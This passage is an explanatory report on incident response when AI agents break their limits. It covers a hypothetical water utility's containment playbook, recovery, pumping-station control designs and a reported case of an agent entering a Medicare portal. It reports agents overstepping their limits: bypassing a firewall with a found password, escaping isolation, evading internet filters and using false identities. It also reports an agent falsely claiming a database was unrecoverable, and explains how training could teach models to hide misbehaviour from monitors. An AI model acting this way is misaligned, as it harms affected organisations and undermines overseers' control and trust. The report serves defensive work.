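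| 02:45 | The security lead takes command, keeps all agents off and gives urgent repairs to technicians | Security lead | A list of the agent's unfinished work |
| 03:15 | Staff check that no system has recorded an action by the agent since 02:14:50, and look for connections that got in while rule 22 was off | Security lead | Connection records from the firewall and telemetry server |
| By noon | Staff search for anything the agent left behind and start rebuilding | Security lead | Copies of whatever they remove |
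| Day 3 | Staff replay the incident against the new controls | Network manager | The test results |
| Day 5 | The agent restarts with permission only to read telemetry | Head of operations | A signed record of the remaining risk |

The gateway's block at 02:14:40 would not be enough to stop this agent, because the agent already has a route around the gateway. The freeze ten seconds later stops it, provided the host accepts the freeze command from the monitor and does not let the agent cancel it.

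Rule 22 is off for two minutes. If switching it back on had to wait for the engineer, the telemetry server would be exposed for at least 16 minutes. The utility can automate this repair because staff have already checked that switching the rule back on cannot interrupt a pump. The same automatic repair on a plant firewall might disconnect an operator who needed the connection.

### What responders can undo

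Staff can restore rule 22 from a saved copy of the firewall's settings, but this won't remove an intruder who connected during the two minutes the rule was off. Staff also have to change the password, because the old one may now be in the model supplier's records.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, a Replit programming agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but the company recovered the database from saved checkpoints. Replit blamed the agent's claim on a hallucination, a false statement generated by the model. Responders should therefore check the backups themselves before accepting an agent's description of the damage.

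Commercial tools can automate part of the recovery. In August 2025, the data-protection company Rubrik released a feature that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. A Rubrik manager told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's control are harder to undo. Restoring a snapshot can also erase later work. If staff restore the utility's whole ticket database to 02:14, they lose the tickets technicians opened afterward, so they may need to reverse the agent's entries one by one instead.

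Some deployers delay an agent's changes so that staff have less to undo. CJ Combs, a consultant, worked on an agent that updated job records for a cleaning-service client and might overwrite good ones. He added another agent that puts new records in a temporary buffer. The utility could buffer tickets in the same way, but not an urgent change to a router.

### Removing what the agent left behind

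An agent may leave behind something that lets it, another agent or an attacker resume the activity. Practice 6 mentions code backdoors and hidden communication channels. The TechRadar article adds new login applications, published software packages, changes to code repositories, notes for other agents, and webhooks, which are automatic messages from one service to another. At the utility, staff should search every system the agent could reach during the run, even those where they have found no harmful action.

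Responders also need to check the agent's memory. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a playbook for memory injection, an attack that plants false or malicious material in an agent's memory. If an injected ticket led the utility agent to save the note "rule 22 is obsolete", the note would still be there on the next run, even with a new token and a new machine.

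Responders may need other organisations' help to remove what an agent leaves on their systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, an agent created an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and used false identities to promote malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute worked with GitHub to remove the material and that GitHub suspended the account.

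Under Practice 7, organisations should rebuild from verified baselines of the model weights, harness code, tool settings and container images (packaged software ready to run). A baseline must match its recorded hash and predate the incident. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the shared package store in May, so an exact copy of the store from June would have included them.

### Checking the repair before a restart

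The agencies say that before restarting an agent, an organisation should patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited. It should also check that the monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. Then it should verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's trajectory.

The utility could replay the incident on an isolated copy of its network by submitting the recorded actions in their original order. Suppose the utility has made three changes since the incident. A filter now hides passwords in old configuration files, the firewall refuses logins from the agent's machine, and the monitor compares logs every ten seconds. In the replay, the filter hides the password, so the agent never reaches the firewall and the other two changes aren't tested. Staff should replay the incident with the filter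 off to test the new firewall rule, and then with both the filter and that rule off to test the monitor. They should also replay some ordinary repairs, since a control that blocks everything would pass the incident test.

A replay follows a fixed script, but a live agent might try something else when refused. After OpenAI's July repair, for example, a replay of the June activity would probably have shown that the old routes were closed, yet agents soon regained internet access. The utility should therefore also run the agent on the isolated copy, with similar tasks and other planted weaknesses.

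The organisation should document the decision to restart, the remaining risk and the lessons from the incident. With a form that had a space for "everything the agents did", OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the message board before evaluations resumed in July.

### Recovery that does not train the model to hide

Developers' response to an incident can also create problems by changing the model. Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make similar behaviour harder to detect later.

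Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 40 of 1,000 training runs, and a monitor catches 36 of them. The developer gives those 36 runs a low score. The other four keep their reward, so training favours whatever they have in common, which may include reasoning that never mentions the forbidden step. After several rounds, the monitor might report fewer incidents even though the agent misbehaves as often as before.

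OpenAI published training guidelines on 29 September that address part of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to reward attempts that succeed by exploiting the test, and to penalise models that try. It also advises against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. Models then gain nothing directly by tidying their reasoning for the grader, so the reasoning stays more useful to monitors. However, penalising only the exploits that are detected can still teach models to use exploits that go unnoticed. It is safer to block the exploit itself, so that trying it earns no reward even if nobody notices.

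The choice of checkpoint also matters. In the OpenAI training run where out-of-scope behaviour increased, restarting from the latest checkpoint would have preserved some of the change. Restarting from an earlier one may remove the change but takes more computing time. A deployer such as the utility does not train the model, but it can ask the developer whether incident transcripts will be used for training.

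### Preparing and timing the response

Under Practice 2, which covers preparation, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set clear indicators and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, run drills that cover everything from detection to reporting, and create channels for outsiders to report incidents. Independent evaluators should assess the controls, monitoring and detection, The Vanguard USA reports. Organisations should also do a structured risk assessment, which can cover several runs, before training, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

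Severity criteria might have changed OpenAI's decision in June to let the run continue. The utility could adopt a rule to stop all agents after any login outside the gateway, even if the login does no visible harm. The engineer on call would then only have to check whether such a login happened.

Published shutdown times come mainly from real incidents. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI began stopping its agents five and a half hours after its alert of 19 July. The comparison is rough because the institute was running a much smaller test and its time is measured from detection, not from the first unsanctioned action.

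SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise that CISA held with companies to talk through a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. This kind of discussion can reveal confusion about who makes decisions, but it cannot measure how quickly an agent stops.

To measure how long it takes to shut down an agent, the utility needs a live drill on a copy of its network. A harmless test agent could write a numbered entry to three services every second, with a sub-agent and a scheduled job doing the same. Staff would start a timer at the alert and record when each service received its last entry. If the software running the agent stopped after ten seconds but the scheduled job continued for six minutes, the shutdown took six minutes. The utility could also measure how fast it can identify every credential an agent can use,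 as the BeyondTrust article suggests.

### The dispute over prompt injection

The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection or by an intentional backdoor in the model. People disagree about whether this helps.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* supports a separate category for uninstructed actions, arguing that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible results look alike. Lawyers writing for Mondaq make a similar point about the summer's disclosures. OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation, Anthropic's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Applying one remedy to all three would leave some of the faults in place. A separate category also makes it easier to study how often agents break limits by themselves.

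The BeyondTrust article objects that the distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown during an incident. The investigator has an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, so the article recommends asking whose credentials the agent used before asking why it acted. The TechRadar article describes the exclusion as a blind spot for companies that use agents. Both articles were written by employees of security vendors, but their point about timing is right. At 02:14:40 in the utility's playbook, nobody has read the ticket that might contain an injection, and waiting to read it would give the agent more time to act.

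Even a complete record may not settle how to classify an incident. Suppose a malicious ticket tells the utility agent to switch off rule 22. The gateway refuses, and the agent then finds and uses the old password, which the ticket never mentioned. The definition does not clearly resolve this case, because the attacker supplied the goal but the agent chose to bypass the control. The utility has to fix its ticket handling and close the route around the gateway.

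These arguments concern different stages of the work. Responders can use a neutral label such as "suspected agent incident" and take the same first steps whatever the cause. Investigators can classify the event later and record more than one cause. Outsiders may still be unable to check the result. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported incidents and found that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

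### Three other frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI's October 2025 framework gives the most guidance on managing a response. It covers preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review, and assigns responsibilities for each activity. When an organisation takes a model offline, for example, the incident commander is accountable, an AI engineer does the work, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. Consulting lawyers at two in the morning could delay the shutdown, so the utility would do better to consult them when it writes the playbook.

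The coalition's list of incident types mostly covers attacks, misuse and poor outputs. An agent that breaks its limits unprompted fits best under "unexpected/harmful outputs", though that label doesn't describe a break-in well. The framework also suggests using material from incidents in later training. Practice 7 does not forbid that, but a developer following both would have to make sure the training does not teach the model to conceal its actions.

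CISA's *JCDC AI Collaborative Playbook* (2025) is mainly about voluntary information sharing between companies and government. ExecutiveGov describes a checklist covering what happened, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. The utility could collect these facts during its response, but the engineer would need another document to determine which access to revoke.

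*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is most useful for investigating after an incident. It sorts possible causes into system factors (such as the model's training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). Investigators can examine these using activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. Because one incident can involve several factors, these categories describe the case of the ticket and the old password better than a choice between "instructed" and "uninstructed" does.

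| Framework | Main purpose | What the utility could use |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, 2025 | Organising the whole response | The division of responsibilities and the containment options |
| CISA, 2025 | Sharing information | The checklist of facts to collect |
| Ezell and colleagues, 2025 | Explaining the cause | The three groups of factors and the records each one requires |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 | Managing control incidents in training and evaluation | The stop for similar agents, and the checks before a restart |

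### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and restarted

After the July attack, both companies stopped some of their work. On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

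Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations in July. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, 23 days after it restarted its largest run. An agent in training got past a filter on internet address look-ups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

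OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company would judge its own readiness under that condition, whereas an outside evaluator could repeat the specific checks in practice 7. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

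OpenAI's training guidelines, published the next day, recommend a live monitor that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run, as well as storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. The guidelines do not cover deployment. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but several of the cases occurred during regular use, where pausing training offers no protection.

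### NIST's plans for SP 800-61

On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. The workshop drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report summarises their views on current practice and its gaps, but does not test which response methods work. Besides containment based on authorization, participants asked for common incident formats, consistent terms and tabletop exercises about agent failures. They also wanted organisations to keep detailed records of the models, identities and outside suppliers that their agents depend on.

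MeriTalk reports that the planned revision of SP 800-61 would cover attacks on AI systems in Part A and might cover misuse and malfunction in a Part B. If NIST writes both, a ticket containing injected instructions would probably fall under Part A, and an agent breaking out on its own under Part B. The utility's engineer may not know which part applies, so she would need both to start with the same steps.

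Related guidance would cover data, models, agents, infrastructure and suppliers. NIST also plans to set up a community of interest to share lessons and run exercises. A task group of its AI Consortium would discuss how to monitor and contain highly capable agents. NIST's road map has no deadlines.

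## What changes when an agent is connected to physical or essential services?

The hypothetical water utility could freeze its agent within seconds because none of the agent's tools controlled a pump. If the utility connected the agent to a pumping station's controls, a wrong command could drain a tank or burst a pipe, and so could stopping the equipment at the wrong moment.

### How a pumping station differs from an office

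Operational technology (OT) controls equipment through loops (NIST, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2023). A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor corrects any difference. Loops repeat at intervals from a few milliseconds to a few minutes, without waiting for a person. In the station's loop, a sensor measures the water level in a hilltop tank, and a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) at the pumping station adjusts the pump. Operators in a control room can change the set point.

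Restarting a water system's controller may interrupt supply, so operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, whereas office staff can usually restart a faulty server. NIST puts human safety first and protection of the physical process second, and considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords makes sense in an office, but in a control room it could lock the operator out during a flood.

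Operational technology (OT) typically lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years for office equipment. Some old controllers have no encryption, error logging or password protection, and too little memory to add them. The manufacturer and the owner must test each update, and the manufacturer may withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security software. The owner may therefore have to place the protections an agent requires between the agent and the controller, rather than on the controller itself.

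Many control protocols also lack authentication. Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common. In its original form, it cannot check who sent a command, so any machine that can reach a controller can send it a new value. Because such a controller cannot check the agent's signed tokens, every command has to go through a gateway that can.

Failures can also spread between services. In an example from NIST, a power company loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its network. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance blacks out a wide area, including water treatment plants.

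### Network layers and independent safety systems

Engineers commonly divide industrial networks into the levels of the Purdue Model. The December 2025 principles on AI in operational technology (OT) use these levels to show where AI might fit. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the principles with seven other agencies. The principles appeared on 3 December, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

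| Level | At the invented utility | AI uses in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank sensor and pump motor | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The pump's controller | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | The station operator's screen | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
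| 4 and 5: business networks | The ticket system and the utility agent | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. The utility agent belongs at level 4.

Hazardous processes may also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, this system brings the process to a safe state. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so a failure in those controls does not disable it. NIST associates such systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes.

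The pumping station in the illustration has simpler protection. A float switch cuts off the pump when the tank is full, a relief valve opens at high pressure, and a thermal switch protects the motor. None of these takes commands from the network, so the agent cannot turn them off. But some newer safety systems exchange data with the ordinary controls. Operators of a plant with such a system need to know exactly what can pass between the two before they connect an agent.

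### The December 2025 principles

CISA and ASD's ACSC organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether operational technology (OT) needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The firmest technical statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". These models may be too unreliable, and they can invent plausible readings. The agent should therefore play no part in deciding whether staff may bypass the float switch or at what pressure the relief valve opens. Predictive models can also be unreliable, losing accuracy as conditions change, for example when a new housing estate alters the town's demand for water.

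The agencies want data to flow out of the OT network without giving the AI system a lasting way back in. At the utility, this could work as follows:

1. The historian sends a copy of its readings every minute to a server in a buffer zone between the OT and office networks.
2. That server checks and logs the data.
3. The agent reads the copy. The OT firewall rejects any connection that starts on the office side.

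A data diode, which is hardware that carries signals in only one direction, can replace the firewall rule. But an agent that can change the firewalls around the buffer zone can still open a return path, so the utility would have to revoke that access.

Attackers look for routes from office networks to physical controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a 2025–2026 campaign against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. According to the security company Dragos, the attackers used Claude and GPT models inside compromised office systems. Claude identified an industrial gateway as a potentially critical target and tried to find routes to the water controls. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had compromised the operational systems.

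Sending data outward can still expose secrets. The agencies warn that network diagrams and descriptions of control logic stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that a model may retain readings used to train it. They tell owners to control where the data goes and whether a supplier may train on it.

Logs must record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts, along with its inputs and outputs and the time of each. If a pump's controller cannot record that identity, the gateway must record it.

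Humans remain responsible for functional safety, meaning that equipment operates correctly enough to prevent physical harm. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without human oversight. The AI's recommendations can go through the owner's normal process for approving changes. Where AI changes control logic directly, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention. Operators also need training to check the AI's output, for example by taking a voltage reading or listening to a pump, and practice running the equipment without AI.

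Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger that switch, and add its possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. They should test it first on separate infrastructure, then on realistic equipment, before using it in production.

The agencies also ask owners to consider whether established technology would meet their needs. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Owners should also require suppliers to disclose AI features in their products and let operators switch those features off.

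### Three designs for the pumping station

In the illustration, the tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres of water and now contains 600, of which the utility reserves 200 for firefighting. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour at night and 220 at the morning peak. The pump can deliver up to 250 an hour. The utility hopes the agent can save money by scheduling more pumping when electricity is cheap.

| Design | A bad output | Sudden loss of the agent |
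|---|---|---|
| The agent only reads exported data | It reports a worn bearing as healthy, and the pump later overheats | The pump continues, and staff return to scheduled inspections |
| The agent recommends a flow, which an operator enters | It recommends 20 cubic metres an hour instead of 200 before the peak | The last flow stays in force until the operator changes it |
| The agent changes the flow, but the controller accepts only 60 to 160 | The controller rejects 900 but accepts 60, even at the peak | The result depends on the controller's fallback |

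With the read-only design, the agent can cause harm only if its reports lead people to act or fail to act. The thermal switch should stop the pump before the motor burns out, but the town still loses its main supply to the tank.

An operator may notice that a recommendation of 20 is missing a zero. If she doesn't, the tank loses 200 cubic metres an hour at the peak and drops to the fire reserve in two hours. The controller should therefore check values that people enter as well as values from the agent.

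For the third design, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to OT, recommends several checks between the AI and the controller: rejecting values beyond the equipment's limits, capping how fast a value can change, flagging anything outside the normal range, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). The invented controller caps changes in flow at 10 cubic metres an hour each minute.

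A value can pass all the automatic limits and still be wrong. The time before the tank reaches its reserve is

time = water above the reserve ÷ (demand − inflow)

At night, with a flow of 60, staff have 400 ÷ (100 − 60) = 10 hours. At the morning peak, with the same flow, they have 400 ÷ (220 − 60) = 2.5 hours. If a technician needs two hours to reach the station, staff have only half an hour to notice the problem. Raising the minimum flow to 120 during the peak would extend the total time to four hours. The utility can choose its limits by working backwards from the time its staff need.

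Limits on each value also miss harmful patterns. The agent could move the flow from 160 to 60 and back every 20 minutes without breaking a rule, putting the pump through 72 cycles a day, so the controller must also limit how often the agent can change the flow. The agent must be able to send a flow value but not reprogram the controller, or it could remove the limits.

### Why an emergency stop may be unsafe

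Suppose the third design is running at 6 a.m. The agent has lowered the flow to 60 and was due to raise it before the 7 a.m. peak, but its server crashes. If the controller keeps the flow at 60, the water in the tank drops to the fire reserve during the morning. The level drops faster if the controller treats the loss of the agent as an emergency and stops the pump.

A sudden stop can also damage the pipe. Moving water has momentum, and a rapid change in its speed sends a pressure wave along the pipe. For an instant stop, engineers estimate the change in pressure as

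density × wave speed × change in water speed

If a pump stops instantly while water is moving at 1 metre a second, and the pressure wave travels at a typical 1,000 metres a second, the pressure change is 1,000 (water's density in kilograms per cubic metre) × 1,000 × 1 = 1 million pascals, or 10 bar. Pressure beyond the pump first drops, which can draw dirty groundwater in through leaks, and then rebounds. The actual change would usually be smaller, because real pumps take time to slow down and many stations have surge protection. If the pump slows evenly over 60 seconds on a 3-kilometre pipe, the estimate is about 0.5 bar.

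The safer fallback is for the controller to resume its own program, which adjusts the flow to the tank's level. At the permitted rate of change, it would raise the flow from 60 to 220 in 16 minutes. Each value from the agent could expire after 15 minutes, so that the controller takes over if no valid new one arrives. A stuck agent that keeps sending the same number would not trigger this, so the controller should also take over whenever the tank falls below, say, 500 cubic metres.

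Responders need to switch the controller to its own program and confirm that the pump is delivering water before they block the agent at the gateway and freeze it. Cutting the station's whole network connection first might leave the control room unable to monitor the tank. Stopping the pump may be right if a pipe has burst or the water is contaminated, but someone who knows the state of the station has to decide.

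In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to make agents stop when they are uncertain and refer the case to a person. An agent at a pumping station can stop making decisions, but the pump may have to keep running. Under CISA's CI Fortify initiative, also from May, utilities should likewise plan to keep essential services running safely for weeks to months while cut off from outside networks, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*.

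Staff may not be able to sustain manual control for long. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The invented utility should find out how many stations its staff can run by hand, and for how many days, before it counts manual control as a fallback. Recovery plans also have to cover outside dependencies, such as a licensing server that the control software may need in order to start.

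### Reported deployments

Some operators already use AI that can write to their control systems. In a SANS survey described by Help Net Security, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control in OT. Of the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, the owners did not know whether the AI could do so.

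That uncertainty arises because a typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation supplier's equipment, and none of the three companies documents whether the combination can send commands. The owner has to test it. The survey covers AI in general, including predictive models, so it does not show that a quarter of these deployments put an agent in control.

Agents themselves seem to be much rarer. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports that only 5.0% of respondents to a survey on AI for protecting industrial systems had agentic AI in production for that purpose, and 16.2% were testing it. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service. Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security, co-sponsored the survey.

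In health care, an agent can harm people without controlling a machine. The HSToday opinion article *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, by former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank, describes Amazon's expansion of its Health AI agent to more than 200 million Prime members. The agent can interpret laboratory results, manage appointments and support prescriptions without a clinician taking part in every routine exchange. The risk of each task depends on what happens to the patient if the agent is wrong.

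### The dispute over access

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also recommend widening access in stages, so the restriction need not be permanent.

The December principles allow more use of AI in control, but they cover predictive models as well as language-model agents. The read-only pumping design fits both documents most easily. Recommendations to an operator fit the December principles, though a recommendation that affects a town's water supply may not count as low-risk. Letting a language-model agent change the flow goes against the May advice, even if the controller has good limits. A small predictive model doing the same narrow job would be easier to test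 and closer to the local control uses in the Purdue table.

Many in the industry want wider use of AI. In the Nozomi Networks survey, 69.9% of respondents thought AI's benefits for industrial cybersecurity outweighed its risks. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, regards the recent agent escapes as near-misses for infrastructure operators. He argues that defenders should use AI to find and close weaknesses before attackers exploit them, because AI can exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also calls for policies that support AI-enabled defences in OT.

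These arguments support using AI to find weaknesses and detect attacks more than they support letting an agent run pumps, because a defensive tool can do much of its work on exported data. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Dragos chief executive Robert M. Lee warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their operational systems. Dragos sells such monitoring, but some SANS respondents did not know whether their AI could send commands, which supports his point.

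Officials also disagree about how much of an agent's work a person must review. At the October conference that MeriTalk covered, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human always had to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred tools that do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

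Both men were discussing agents in government agencies, but the staffing problem would be similar at a utility. If an agent recommended a new flow every 15 minutes for each of 40 stations, spending one minute on each review would keep almost three people busy full-time. If operators reviewed only the recommendations outside a normal range, the controllers' limits would have to protect the stations from errors in the ones they skipped.

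### IEC 62443 and sector rules

IEC 62443 is the established international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. At the utility, the pump's controller and the operator's screen could form one zone and the office network another, with the buffer server on the conduit between them.

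Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following the standards should face little risk from AI embedded in its equipment. The network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless someone has permitted it. This is a good defence against hidden connections to a supplier's cloud. But in the third pumping design, the utility has permitted a conduit for the agent's flow values, so a bad value can travel through it and the controller's limits have to catch it.

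Large power companies in North America must also follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which apply to covered systems whether or not they use AI. Ewbank argues in HSToday that existing frameworks in health care, including the security rules of the US health privacy law, do not address decisions made by agents. She wants mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure: protection against prompt injection, a documented way for humans to override important decisions, logs of every autonomous action, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent.

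Some basic security practices for operational technology (OT) have no binding rules. In October 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told CISA that no directive sets minimum OT practices for federal civilian agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. Government auditors had just found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. A directive would not bind private or local utilities, though they could use it as a model. Advice already exists, including a joint guide that CISA (2026) and other US agencies published in April on applying zero trust to OT. Zero trust means verifying each request instead of trusting a machine because of its location on the network.

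Many water utilities have more urgent problems than choosing an agent design. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that a utility may have one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. That person should disconnect the exposed controllers from the internet and set new passwords on them before giving any agent access.

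## Who must be told, and who answers for what, when several organisations are involved?

A water utility with one IT person would need outside help to investigate an agent. The developer and the cloud company each hold part of the evidence, as does any other organisation whose network the agent enters.

### Who holds the evidence and who can stop the agent

Suppose the hypothetical utility's agent searches for a router manual and finds a leaked password for the router manufacturer's support server. It logs in and copies configuration files that the manufacturer keeps for other customers, without disrupting any systems.

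| Organisation | Evidence it holds | How it can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model version and its training records; often the model's input, output and reasoning | Refuse requests from the utility's account, or withdraw the model version |
| Deployer (the utility) | Instructions, tickets, approvals, gateway and token records | Freeze the run, block it at the gateway, revoke the utility's tokens |
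| Cloud or tool supplier | Records of its machines, connections and tool calls; sometimes snapshots | Suspend the machine, the account or the tool's key |
| Affected party (the router manufacturer) | Its own records of logins, files read and settings changed | Disable the leaked password, block the connection, take the server offline |

None of these organisations can work out alone what happened that night. The manufacturer sees a valid login from a cloud company's address. The login could be a thief's, and the manufacturer cannot trace it to the utility. The utility knows that its agent logged in, but not how sensitive the copied files were. Only the developer can check whether the same model version is behaving this way for its other customers. The manufacturer can lock the agent out of one server, but it cannot stop the agent from trying other companies.

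Participants in NIST's May workshop saw the same problem, ExecutiveGov reports. Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control both the technical records and the means of repair, and the way an organisation buys AI can limit its access to them. A utility that buys its agent through a reseller, for example, may have no contract with the developer. The participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, incident notices and evidence. For the utility, such terms might look like this:

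| Term | What the utility could ask for |
|---|---|
| Access to logs | Complete records of its own runs within 24 hours of a request |
| Notice | A first warning within 24 hours of any suspicion that an agent acted outside its task, then an update every three days |
| Cooperation | A contact who can pause the agent at any hour, and permission to pass records to affected parties and authorities |
| Retention | Records kept for a year, and longer on request during an investigation |

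These periods are only illustrations. CISA's voluntary performance goals let the buyer choose the period. They recommend that contracts require vendors to report incidents "within a risk-informed time frame", according to NAESB's *CISA Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPG) 2.0 Excerpts*.

The National Law Review article also advises companies to review confidentiality and indemnity clauses. An ordinary confidentiality clause could prevent the utility from showing the manufacturer the agent's transcript. The article also recommends running some investigations under a lawyer's direction so that the findings stay legally protected. This protection can conflict with telling victims what happened, so the utility should keep its timeline and logs separate from any legal advice about them.

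Contracts bind only the organisations that sign them. The router manufacturer never agreed to deal with the utility's agent, and Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, had no part in OpenAI's tests.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It first tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

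The timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Most of it is based on emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
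| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the flaw. The agency rates the impact "low", tells the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers |
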